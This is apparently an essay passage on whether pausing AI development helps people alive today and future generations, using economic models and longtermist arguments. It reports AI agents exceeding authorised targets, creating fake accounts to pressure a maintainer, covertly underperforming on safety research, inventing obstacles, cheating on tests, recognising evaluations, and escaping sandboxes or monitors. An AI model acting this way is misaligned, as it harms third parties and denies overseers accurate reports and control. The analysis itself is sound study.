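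When the planner can choose how long to pause, the best length in Houlden's original table was often zero. In August 2025 he reported that his code had stopped at the best nearby answer and missed better ones further away. With the code corrected, pausing is worthwhile in cases where the table had shown no pause. But these models leave out deaths that AI could prevent, so they understate the harm a pause would do to existing people.

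Binder's 2021 model considers only survival and leaves out growth. In Bostrom's summary, the best launch date comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose a launch today has a 90% chance of success, and another year of research would raise that to 91%. That is a proportional improvement of about 1.1%, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of some other disaster destroying humanity during that year is lower than that.

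If research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year and the background hazard is 0.1%, the best time to launch under this rule is when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. A person who cares only about their own survival would replace the 0.1% with their yearly chance of dying from any cause. At the world's current death rate of about 0.8% a year, they would launch once the AI risk had fallen to about 7%.

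### Putting a price on safety

In all these models, safety improves at a fixed rate or not at all, but governments could also try to pay to speed up that improvement. Economists estimate how much this would be worth using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that analysts get such figures by asking people, or by observing what they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The method is more reliable for pricing a small change in risk than for judging a gamble with a 25% chance of death, because nobody would agree to die for $10 million.

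Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values each American life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spreading that amount over twenty years would justify spending around 5% of GDP a year if the money removed the whole risk. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that few people think the 4% was the ideal amount.

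Jones models a case in which AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Because money might not remove the whole risk, he assumes that spending can remove at most half of it, and that removing half of the removable part would take an entire year's GDP. In the March 2025 draft, the optimal policy for a planner who counts only the living is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If the planner also values one future generation as large as the present population, optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, again counting only the living. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations, though it was zero in a third of them.

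These figures are too high by Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point, at $10 million a life, is worth about $33,000. The figures are too high because the model includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. The table shows the results when the same model includes the cost of all ten years.

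| Assumptions | Yearly spending, Jones's method | Yearly spending, full cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, only the living count | 15.8% of GDP | nothing |
| 2% risk, only the living count | 23.2% | nothing |
| 5% risk, only the living count | 33% | 8.3% |
| 1% risk, one future generation also counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 1% risk, only the living count, spending ten times as effective | 5.2% | 2.0% |

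Including future generations makes a bigger difference to the result after the correction. In Jones's version, adding one future generation roughly doubles an already enormous budget. When the full cost is counted, adding one raises the budget from zero to about 5% of GDP.

People who care only about the living can still have good reason to spend heavily to reduce AI risk. On Jones's assumptions about how effective spending is, it is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. His assumption about effectiveness also looks pessimistic for the first few billion dollars, since in his model spending a full year of American GDP, nearly $30 trillion, removes only a quarter of the risk.

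In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even without valuing future generations. That may well be right, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than in his baseline. Nobody has good measurements of how much safety a given budget would buy.

Shulman and Thornley make a more modest case that does not rely on Jones's model. They consider a set of American programmes against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing up to $400 billion over ten years. They assume these would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting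 at 7% a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today.

The benefit to living Americans alone therefore exceeds the cost, even with a low value per life and a high discount rate. The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is the pair's own judgement. They defend it as a modest assumption because it means the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in one in a thousand worlds like ours.

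Most of the money would go to biological defences, with at most about $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the same valuation, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000, so even someone who thinks AI is quite safe could support that budget.

### Accepting the risk and paying to reduce it

Someone can consistently favour both an early launch and a large safety budget, just as a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation still wants the surgeon to sterilise the instruments. In Jones's example with γ = 2 and halved mortality, launching at a 10% risk is better than never launching, because the risk is below the 29% cutoff. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would still be worth $100,000 to each American, or about $33 trillion in total.

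High hopes for medicine make safety more valuable, because people have more to lose if the launch fails. If people would live another 40 years after a successful launch, removing one percentage point of the risk of failure adds 0.4 years to their life expectancy. If they would live another 1,400 years, it adds 14. Fear of other disasters makes safety less valuable. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), extinction risk leads people to discount the future, as ordinary mortality does, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction.

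People alive today have the most reason to support safety measures that cost money but don't delay the launch, such as hiring more researchers or testing systems while developers are still building them. If a measure does postpone the launch, some people will die whom AI could have saved, so it has to pass something like the one-point rule. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. This would probably make development safer but slightly slower.

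AI companies have too little reason to pay for this themselves, since most of the people a failed launch would kill are not their owners or staff. Competition makes the problem worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to deploy AGI, and compares them with a planner who counts the damage from a catastrophe twice because both rivals would suffer it. The planner requires a larger benefit before deploying than the rivals do. The rival that worries most about extinction and trusts the other's precautions least has the strongest incentive to hurry. Competition could therefore lead to a launch that is too early and too dangerous even by the standards of people who give future generations no weight.

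## Whether slowing AI would make it safer

Competition may lead companies to launch AI too early, but slowing them down protects people only if the extra time makes AI safer. Premise 4 of the case for acceleration is that the extra time would improve safety very little.

### Safety through use

Barnett argues from the history of technology that people made aircraft, cars, lifts and anaesthesia safe by using them in large numbers, seeing what went wrong and fixing it in later versions. Nobody did so by halting development to think about the dangers, and he thinks laboratory experiments alone rarely achieve much. He believes AI works the same way. Over several years, language models have become better at doing what users want and at staying within the limits their developers set. He thinks a halt would mostly interrupt that process.

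But people learned from those accidents because most people survived them. Investigators can study the wreckage of a crashed aircraft, whereas nobody would be left to correct the next version of an AI that killed everyone. Learning from use can still prevent extinction if weaker systems fail first and developers learn from those failures how to make stronger ones safe. Sceptics doubt that the lessons will carry over, since a system that cannot overpower anyone gives little evidence of what it would do if it could. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

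Learning from accidents also takes time. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months while engineers worked out what to change. The forum user titotal, replying to Barnett, agreed that people adapt to a technology as it spreads but said this is harder when change is very fast. A pause on training more powerful models would leave the existing ones in use, so developers could keep learning from them. Barnett's argument from history is therefore a better argument against banning the use of AI than against building the next system more slowly.

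Barnett also says he cannot think of a historical case where general caution about a momentous change clearly proved right, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly. Such cases would be hard to spot, because historians cannot observe a disaster that caution prevented.

### How models behaved in 2026

In his January essay, Barnett wrote that current models seem genuinely ethical in the vast majority of conversations. He accepted that this could logically be a pretence meant to make people complacent, but saw no evidence that it was. Research that spring by a team working with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave his view some support. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case.

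In July, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet during an AISI test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It found 19 instances of unauthorised action across 122 attempts, according to a technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

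AISI was partly to blame. It had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution. It believes this pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. It told Cyber Daily it had not realised that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people.

AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, is more troubling. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when they asked the same model about such an attack separately, it often said the attack would be harmful. The model was not necessarily pretending, since a model can fail to act on what it says without any plan to deceive. But Barnett infers that models are ethical largely from how they treat users, and this result shows that good conduct in conversation is weak evidence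 of good conduct in a long, difficult task.

OpenAI's report of 4 November is closer to what Barnett said he had not seen. Staff using GPT-6 Astra for safety research noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and the others as research into making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capability research, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the sessions that had worried staff, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

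*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome, reports that OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or obstructing safety research as part of a strategy. OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is too much caution. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by 50%. The gap almost disappeared, falling to 0.75 percentage points, when researchers excluded every run in which Astra's reasoning showed even a brief ethical doubt. Some of the tasks, such as training a model to evade monitoring, could reasonably raise such doubts, but Astra did less work without saying so when it could have refused openly.

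People found this fault by using the model at work, just as Barnett would expect. However, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no such gap, and Astra's appeared and grew during its training. Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, took the finding as a sign that developers do not understand their systems and should back off. The finding also affects how much a delay would improve safety. Researchers increasingly rely on AI for safety work, and if the AI does that work badly without their noticing, they will make less progress in a year. That would support premise 4, but only because AI turned out to be harder to make safe than people hoped.

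Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat, for example by passing a check without doing the task. In December the AI safety startup Gray Swan published tests of models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Models whose weights anyone can download were among the worst.

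The low scores show that developers can make models that rarely cheat, which helps Barnett's argument. But wide use alone doesn't prevent cheating, since some of the worst models come from large companies with plenty of users. The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and the next best model 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Nobody knows how to convert such figures into a probability of catastrophe. Gray Swan argues that cheating on small tasks points to larger problems when the stakes are higher, and that even low rates add up because agents get many chances to cheat every day (both remarks are quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

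### Better and worse from one model to the next

Some faults disappeared quickly. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company built an evaluation of whether models would go beyond their authorised target when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic replayed an incident involving Mythos 5 with two newer models and found that they took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates it called concerning. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

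Other results got worse. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than its two predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set and at reporting what it had done, so OpenAI cancelled its release (Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). According to OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

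Good test results are also becoming harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra often recognised that it was being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this. According to Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that its own tests of GPT-6 Astra provided little evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. A model might behave well in a test because it is well aligned or because it knows it is being watched. Nobody has shown that present models hide misalignment as part of a plan, as Häggström fears a superintelligence would, but Barnett's claim that such deception is only a logical possibility was harder to defend in December 2026 than in January.

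### Estimates of the danger

People who have thought hard about AI disagree widely about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Barnett's essay, put the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. The median AI researcher in the survey Charles Jones cites put existential risk at 5% or 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

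In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Grilo's covers extinction from any cause within a decade, while Christiano's covers a loss of control, which some people might survive.

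For the question of delay, what matters is how far an extra year would lower the estimate. But a high estimate makes waiting easier to justify, because there is more risk to remove and less chance of a successful launch to postpone. If the catastrophe probability is p, and s is again the share of deaths that AI-driven medicine would prevent, a one-year delay is worthwhile for existing people if it removes more than this fraction of the risk:

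0.83% × s × (1 − p)/p

| Catastrophe probability | Share of the risk a year must remove, if AI would prevent every death | If AI would prevent a quarter of cardiovascular and cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41% | 5% |
| 5% | 16% | 2% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 0.04% | 0.005% |

A low enough estimate of the danger is therefore almost enough to establish Premise 4. On Grilo's figure, even removing the entire risk would justify a delay of only about six minutes. But if the risk is 50%, a defender of the premise would have to show that a year of work by the world's safety researchers removes less than a hundredth of the danger. Nobody has measured how much it removes. The events of 2026 suggest that a few months are enough to fix a particular fault, but they do not show whether fixing such faults makes a future superintelligence less likely to kill people.

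### How a pause could backfire

All of this assumes that a delay can only make AI safer or leave the danger unchanged. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides postponing the benefits.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If governments ignore warnings about AI and no disaster follows, the people who gave them lose credibility. A campaign for a pause could also turn AI into a polarised political issue, drive some supporters to violence, or provoke AI companies into playing down the danger and sidelining the researchers who study it.

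A pause with gaps creates other problems. Development could move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, or continue in secret. An exemption for national security would shift it to the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. Badly designed rules might add paperwork without reducing the danger. If chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody was allowed to train large models, capabilities could leap suddenly when the pause ended, without giving society a chance to get used to the steps in between.

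A pause without gaps has its own dangers. Enforcing it might require surveillance and control that outlast the original purpose, and a temporary measure could become permanent. Bostrom compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water. A swimmer who sincerely means to go in can keep putting it off, and governments might likewise postpone the launch each time the date came. The launch could also be repeatedly postponed if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

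Bostrom's list of dangers shows that an extra year of delay under a bad policy could do more harm than good. He gives no probabilities, so the list does not show that a pause would be harmful on balance. Reducing some of the dangers also increases others, since a stricter pause drives less work elsewhere but requires more power for its enforcers. He adds that a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, for instance by attracting money to safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

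### Who does the pausing

The dangers of a pause depend greatly on who pauses and why. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution were very clear, the competitor might agree to pause too. But in early 2026 he could not tell which company was ahead, and thought any lead was a few months.

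A government moratorium could last longer and would bring more risk of bureaucracy, military takeover of the work and abuse of power by the government. Bostrom thinks it would be less likely to last too long if officials imposed it for practical reasons than if it came from a mass movement that stigmatized the idea of superintelligence. He considers it better in theory for governments to allow AGI once it meets a safety standard, but they would struggle to define the standard precisely enough.

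An international ban with good inspections would keep countries from exempting their own militaries, but it would also leave nowhere for development to continue, making the ban more likely to become permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, though they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and suggest creating a team of genetically enhanced geniuses to help it do so safely. Without strict enforcement, the countries that refused to join would carry on alone. Bostrom sees more promise in a fixed-term pause if American and Chinese projects are level as they approach dangerous systems. Both countries could suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

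The kind of pause with the fewest side effects is also the shortest, so it suits problems that researchers can solve in weeks or months, preferably by working on the finished system, where Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest. If alignment needs a decade of basic research, only governments could impose a long enough pause, and they would have to accept most of the dangers Bostrom lists.

### OpenAI's two pauses

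OpenAI tried the shortest kind of pause twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to isolate its research systems better and to monitor more of what the models did. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that smaller ones were producing well-behaved models.

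On 20 September, about a month after that announcement, a research model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to be offline. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. That was slow by OpenAI's own standard, announced in August, that staff should halt suspicious activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. The first pause had therefore left a gap in the restrictions, but OpenAI did detect the model's use of it.

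OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

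Outside checks were less complete. On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company was training its frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before each model moved to wider use.

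The pauses made it harder for a model to escape and easier to catch one that tried. There is much less evidence that they changed what the models were inclined to do. Staff first noticed Astra's poor work on safety research two days after OpenAI announced the first pause, and the company still had not identified the cause when it published its findings in November. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its safety tests in September. Better containment is still useful because it lets researchers study a badly behaved model without endangering anyone else. It is unclear how much containment would help against a system far better at hacking than its guards.

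Even if the two pauses together delayed AI-driven medicine by their full 25 days, and that medicine would have prevented every death, they would be worthwhile for existing people if they lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. The actual delay was probably shorter, because other companies kept working. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it had no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in June an Anthropic blog post had called for a global pause. A company can want everyone to stop but refuse to stop alone without contradicting itself. If its rivals think the same way, voluntary pauses will probably continue to last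 only weeks.

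## The longtermist case for caution and whether it fits AI

Someone who considers only people alive today has to weigh each year of delay against the safety it adds. Longtermists also count everyone who might live later, and most of them think this settles the question in favour of caution. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, the classic statement of their argument, begins by making a case for speed.

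### From the cost of delay to the cost of extinction

Stars pour their energy into empty space, and Bostrom regards this as a waste, because an advanced civilisation could use it to support people living happy lives. To estimate the loss, he takes the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs at most about 10^17. If computers can run human minds, the supercluster could support

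10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

minds at once. Each century of delay in settling it then costs about 10^38 lives, or some 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could run a mind, he also supposes ten billion biological people around each star. That makes 10^23 people at a time, and a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

A utilitarian who stopped there would want technology to advance as fast as possible. But a delay uses up only a sliver of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future after space settlement lasts T years and is equally good throughout. A delay of d years loses d/T of its value, and lowering existential risk by Δp gains roughly Δp of it. The two are equal when

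d = Δp × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to ten million years, the figure for which "Astronomical Waste" is best known.

Barnett would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered extinction risk by one percentage point. On these assumptions he would be turning down an extraordinary bargain. With 10^23 people at a time, a billion years holds about 10^30 lives. The delay loses 10^22 of them, and the lower risk saves an expected 10^28, a million times as many. The 600 million or so people who would die during the delay make no difference to the result. Even the utilitarian's reason for disliking delay has little to do with them, since nearly all the lives it costs are those of people around distant stars. (Although Bostrom meant the cost of delay by "astronomical waste", later writers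 mostly use the phrase for the cost of never expanding at all.)

The conclusion does not depend on humanity settling space. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) collects rough estimates of how many people could live under various scenarios. The last column of the table shows the smallest cut in extinction risk that would outweigh 600 million deaths if every future life counted as much as a present one.

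| Scenario | Future lives | Cut in risk that outweighs 600 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10^14 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10^18 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 1 in 1.7 × 10^18 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 1 in 1.7 × 10^27 |

Doubts about the larger scenarios have little effect on the expected number of future people. A 50% chance that there will be none only halves it. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, instead of ten billion per century for one million years, multiplies it by about 100.

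Bostrom says the argument also works for people who value friendship, beauty or noble character as well as happiness, so long as more of these things is better. He says it still holds with some discounting of the future, but a constant discount rate would have to be tiny. Reducing risk by one percentage point justifies only ten years of delay at a rate of 0.1% a year, and about four months at 3%. Most utilitarians refuse to discount welfare just because it comes later. But they still have to allow for the chance that something else will destroy civilisation, and a constant yearly chance of that has much the same effect as a discount rate.

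### If AI survives the people it kills

Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, which could leave a dead planet behind. But an AI that killed everyone would presumably still be running afterwards. It might build its own civilisation and spread through the universe, so most of the future Bostrom describes could still happen without humans. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would kill eight billion people, and he thinks we should weigh those deaths against the billions of lives AI could save.

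Barnett describes Bostrom's argument as being only about risks that permanently eliminate intelligent life, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a drastic and permanent loss of potential. Barnett could have argued more strongly from Bostrom's higher estimate, in which all the minds run on computers. Anyone who relies on that estimate cannot dismiss an AI civilisation for being digital, and needs some other reason to think it would be worth less.

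It would not have to be worth much less. Let k be the value of an AI-run future as a fraction of the value of a human-run one. If the chance of takeover is small, preventing one is worth a delay of about

d = Δp × (1 − k) × T

With k at 0.9, one percentage point still justifies a delay of a million years. An impartial utilitarian would refuse Barnett's ten-year delay only if k were above 0.999999. The forum user Denkenberger made this objection in a comment on Barnett's essay. Some people argue that an AI takeover would make the universe better, and many more argue that it would make it worse, but the universe is extremely unlikely to have almost exactly the same value either way.

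An AI-run future could also be better, in which case preventing a takeover would make the long-term future worse. In an earlier exchange, Barnett said both possibilities were plausible and people should suspend judgement. Denkenberger's objection shows that the difference is probably enormous, but not which future is better. Yet a utilitarian who maximises expected value cannot set the question aside. The average over possible values of k would have to be within about a millionth of 1 for Barnett's trade to be a close call, and vague evidence gives no reason to expect such a precise balance.

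One reason to put the average value of k below 1 is that the AI might not be conscious. Barnett quotes Bostrom's image of "a Disneyland without children", a world full of marvels with nobody there to enjoy them. Barnett thinks this worry assumes, without justification, that biological tissue has a special quality that computers lack. Greaves and MacAskill agree that the leading theories allow for digital consciousness. But the systems that take over might still not be conscious. If there is a 20% chance that they won't be, and their future is otherwise as good as ours, k averages 0.8 and one percentage point is worth two million years.

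Conscious AI might also have a very strange inner life. Dylan Richardson, another commenter on Barnett's essay, imagined minds that exist only in short episodes, or that feel agony that only human approval relieves. He doubted that such beings would build a civilisation. His doubt seems less likely to apply to an AI that had defeated humanity and kept its own power stations running, since it would have to plan over years. But an AI doesn't need to be happy, or even conscious, to plan well.

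Paul Christiano distinguishes whether an AI can suffer or flourish from whether satisfying its preferences would be good, and thinks the second question matters more in the long run. An AI could fill the galaxy with happy people or with miserable workers, whether or not it had experiences of its own.

The replacement argument does not apply to AI disasters that would leave no successors. Toby Tremlett pointed out in a comment on Barnett's essay that people might use AI to develop a bioweapon that killed everyone before AI could sustain itself. The power stations would then fail, and the AI would stop too. Vasco Grilo puts the risk of extinction over the next decade at one in ten million. Even if the risk is that low, a standard utilitarian considering a billion-year future should wait a hundred years to remove it, while someone who counts only people alive today should wait no more than a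 few minutes.

The bioweapon is also an exception to a symmetry that Barnett relies on. He argues that AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity would be powerful enough to cure ageing, and that people could direct it to either end "just as easily". A commenter called Aaron replied that curing ageing is a narrow goal, whereas destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal pursued on a large enough scale. Even if the same abilities are enough for both, the two outcomes need not be equally likely.

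### Whether the argument favours the human species

Barnett has also argued that the usual case for delaying AI is less impartial than its supporters believe. Utilitarians traditionally value a being's welfare or preferences regardless of its species. Yet many who appeal to astronomical waste don't try to show that AIs would lack welfare or create less of it. He concludes that they rely on an unstated preference for the human species. Every generation dies and leaves the world to new people, and he doubts that impartial utilitarians should mind much more if AIs took their place. As a test, he suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" and asking whether the argument still sounds fair.

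The charge does not apply to every longtermist. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of ours with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. When Denkenberger wrote of keeping humanity in control, he too said he did not mean only biological humans. Longtermists can also argue for delay without preferring one species to another, because a takeover would be hard to undo and people are still learning what kinds of AI would make good successors. One forum user argued that raising the chance of a wonderful future rather than a mediocre one by 2% matters far more than reaching it ten years sooner. If the mediocre future would be half as good and the future lasts a billion years, the 2% increase matters a million times more.

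Other critics accepted that they favour humanity but denied that this was a mistake. One told Barnett that the next generation will share many of our values because it shares our genes and culture, while an AI might share hardly any. Barnett replied that the AIs people build will not be arbitrary minds, because developers train them on human data. Such training is a good reason to expect AIs to understand human values, but a weaker reason to expect them to act on those values. Claude Mythos 5, for example, carried out the kind of attack that it often described as harmful.

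In a discussion on LessWrong, someone who opposed replacing humanity said that preferring humans is hardwired, like preferring one's own family. A reader answered that an urge to hurt one's opponents is hardwired too, and described working hard to suppress it. Another reader replied that this urge gets in the way of other things people want, whereas they can keep their attachment to humanity without giving much up. The first reader disagreed, arguing that a world reserved for humans might contain less joy and variety than one with room for conscious AIs.

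Favouring humanity can be an error only if there are moral facts that hold whatever people value. If there are, species might turn out to be morally irrelevant, and the preference would then be a prejudice. Barnett is a moral anti-realist and does not claim that his own outlook is more reasonable than anyone else's. He argues only that a preference for humanity is an extra premise that impartial utilitarianism does not supply.

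If that is right, the charge of speciesism limits the argument but does not refute it. Someone who wants humanity's descendants to inherit the universe can care about all 10^23 of them and oppose even a small risk of losing them to AI. But they cannot claim that concern for welfare alone would lead someone without this preference to the same conclusion.

Barnett doubts that most people care much about the human species. He imagines giving everyone alive a choice between a hundred years in utopia, followed by a painless death and a world left to conscious aliens, and two brutal years, followed by a painful death and a world left to new humans. He suspects most people would choose utopia. They probably would, but the choice also determines how their own lives go. It would measure how much they care about humanity's survival only if they fared equally well either way.

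### If people lose control anyway

Barnett replied to Denkenberger that preventing a takeover today might only postpone it. If humans will eventually lose control anyway, prevention gives them only a little more time in charge, and even thousands of years would be brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger also thinks humans will probably lose control eventually. But he answered, again under Barnett's essay, that the argument works only if this is certain. Even if the probability were 99.9999999%, he wrote, the stakes of keeping control would be astronomical.

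Next to eight billion lives, they would be. But a utilitarian also has to count what a delay costs the future, which is astronomical too. Let q be the chance that preventing a takeover now leads to lasting human control. If the present risk of takeover is small, the longest delay worth accepting is about

d = Δp × T × q(1 − k) / (k + q(1 − k))

The fraction divides the value that preventing a takeover adds to the future by the value of the future that the delay would postpone. The table uses a one-percentage-point cut in risk and a billion-year future.

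| Value of an AI-run future compared with a human-run one | Control certain to last | 1% chance that it lasts | One-in-a-billion chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 10 million years | 10 million years | 10 million years |
| Half as good | 5 million years | 99,000 years | 4 days |
| Nine tenths as good | 1 million years | 11,000 years | 10 hours |

Denkenberger's answer works easily if the chance of lasting control is 1%. At his most extreme figure, one in a billion, it fails unless an AI-run future would be nearly worthless. His answer would be stronger if the future were longer. Greaves and MacAskill note that an interstellar civilisation could last about ten trillion years, which would make every delay in the table 10,000 times longer, so the four days would become about a century.

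However, there is little reason to put the chance of lasting control as low as one in a billion. Being that sure would require an extremely accurate forecast of how power will change hands over the next few thousand years, and Barnett himself insists that nobody can make such forecasts.

A delay might also affect what comes after human control. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper says that superintelligence is likely to be influential and long-lasting, so early influence on its values is unlikely to fade. If more time helped developers create better successors, it would raise k even if humans later lost power. Barnett questions whether values will ever become fixed at a particular moment. If they do, he thinks people who speed AI up could influence the outcome too.

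### Whether the effects would last

Barnett's third reply is that policy should rest on effects that people can foresee. Experts with plenty of data disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years. Hardly anyone would support a ruinous war because of a calculation that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years, and he sees no reason to trust such calculations about AI.

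Longtermists answer that extinction is unusual because it lasts. According to the forum post *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, they do not need to forecast the far future in detail, only to steer the world towards or away from "attractor states", conditions that tend to persist once the world has entered them. If everyone dies this century, there will be no people in a million years, and predicting this does not require knowing what they would otherwise have been doing. Charlie Guthmann gave Barnett the example of an observer five million years ago who learned that humans were going to evolve. The observer could not have predicted much about the chimpanzees' future, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and that chimpanzees would become fewer.

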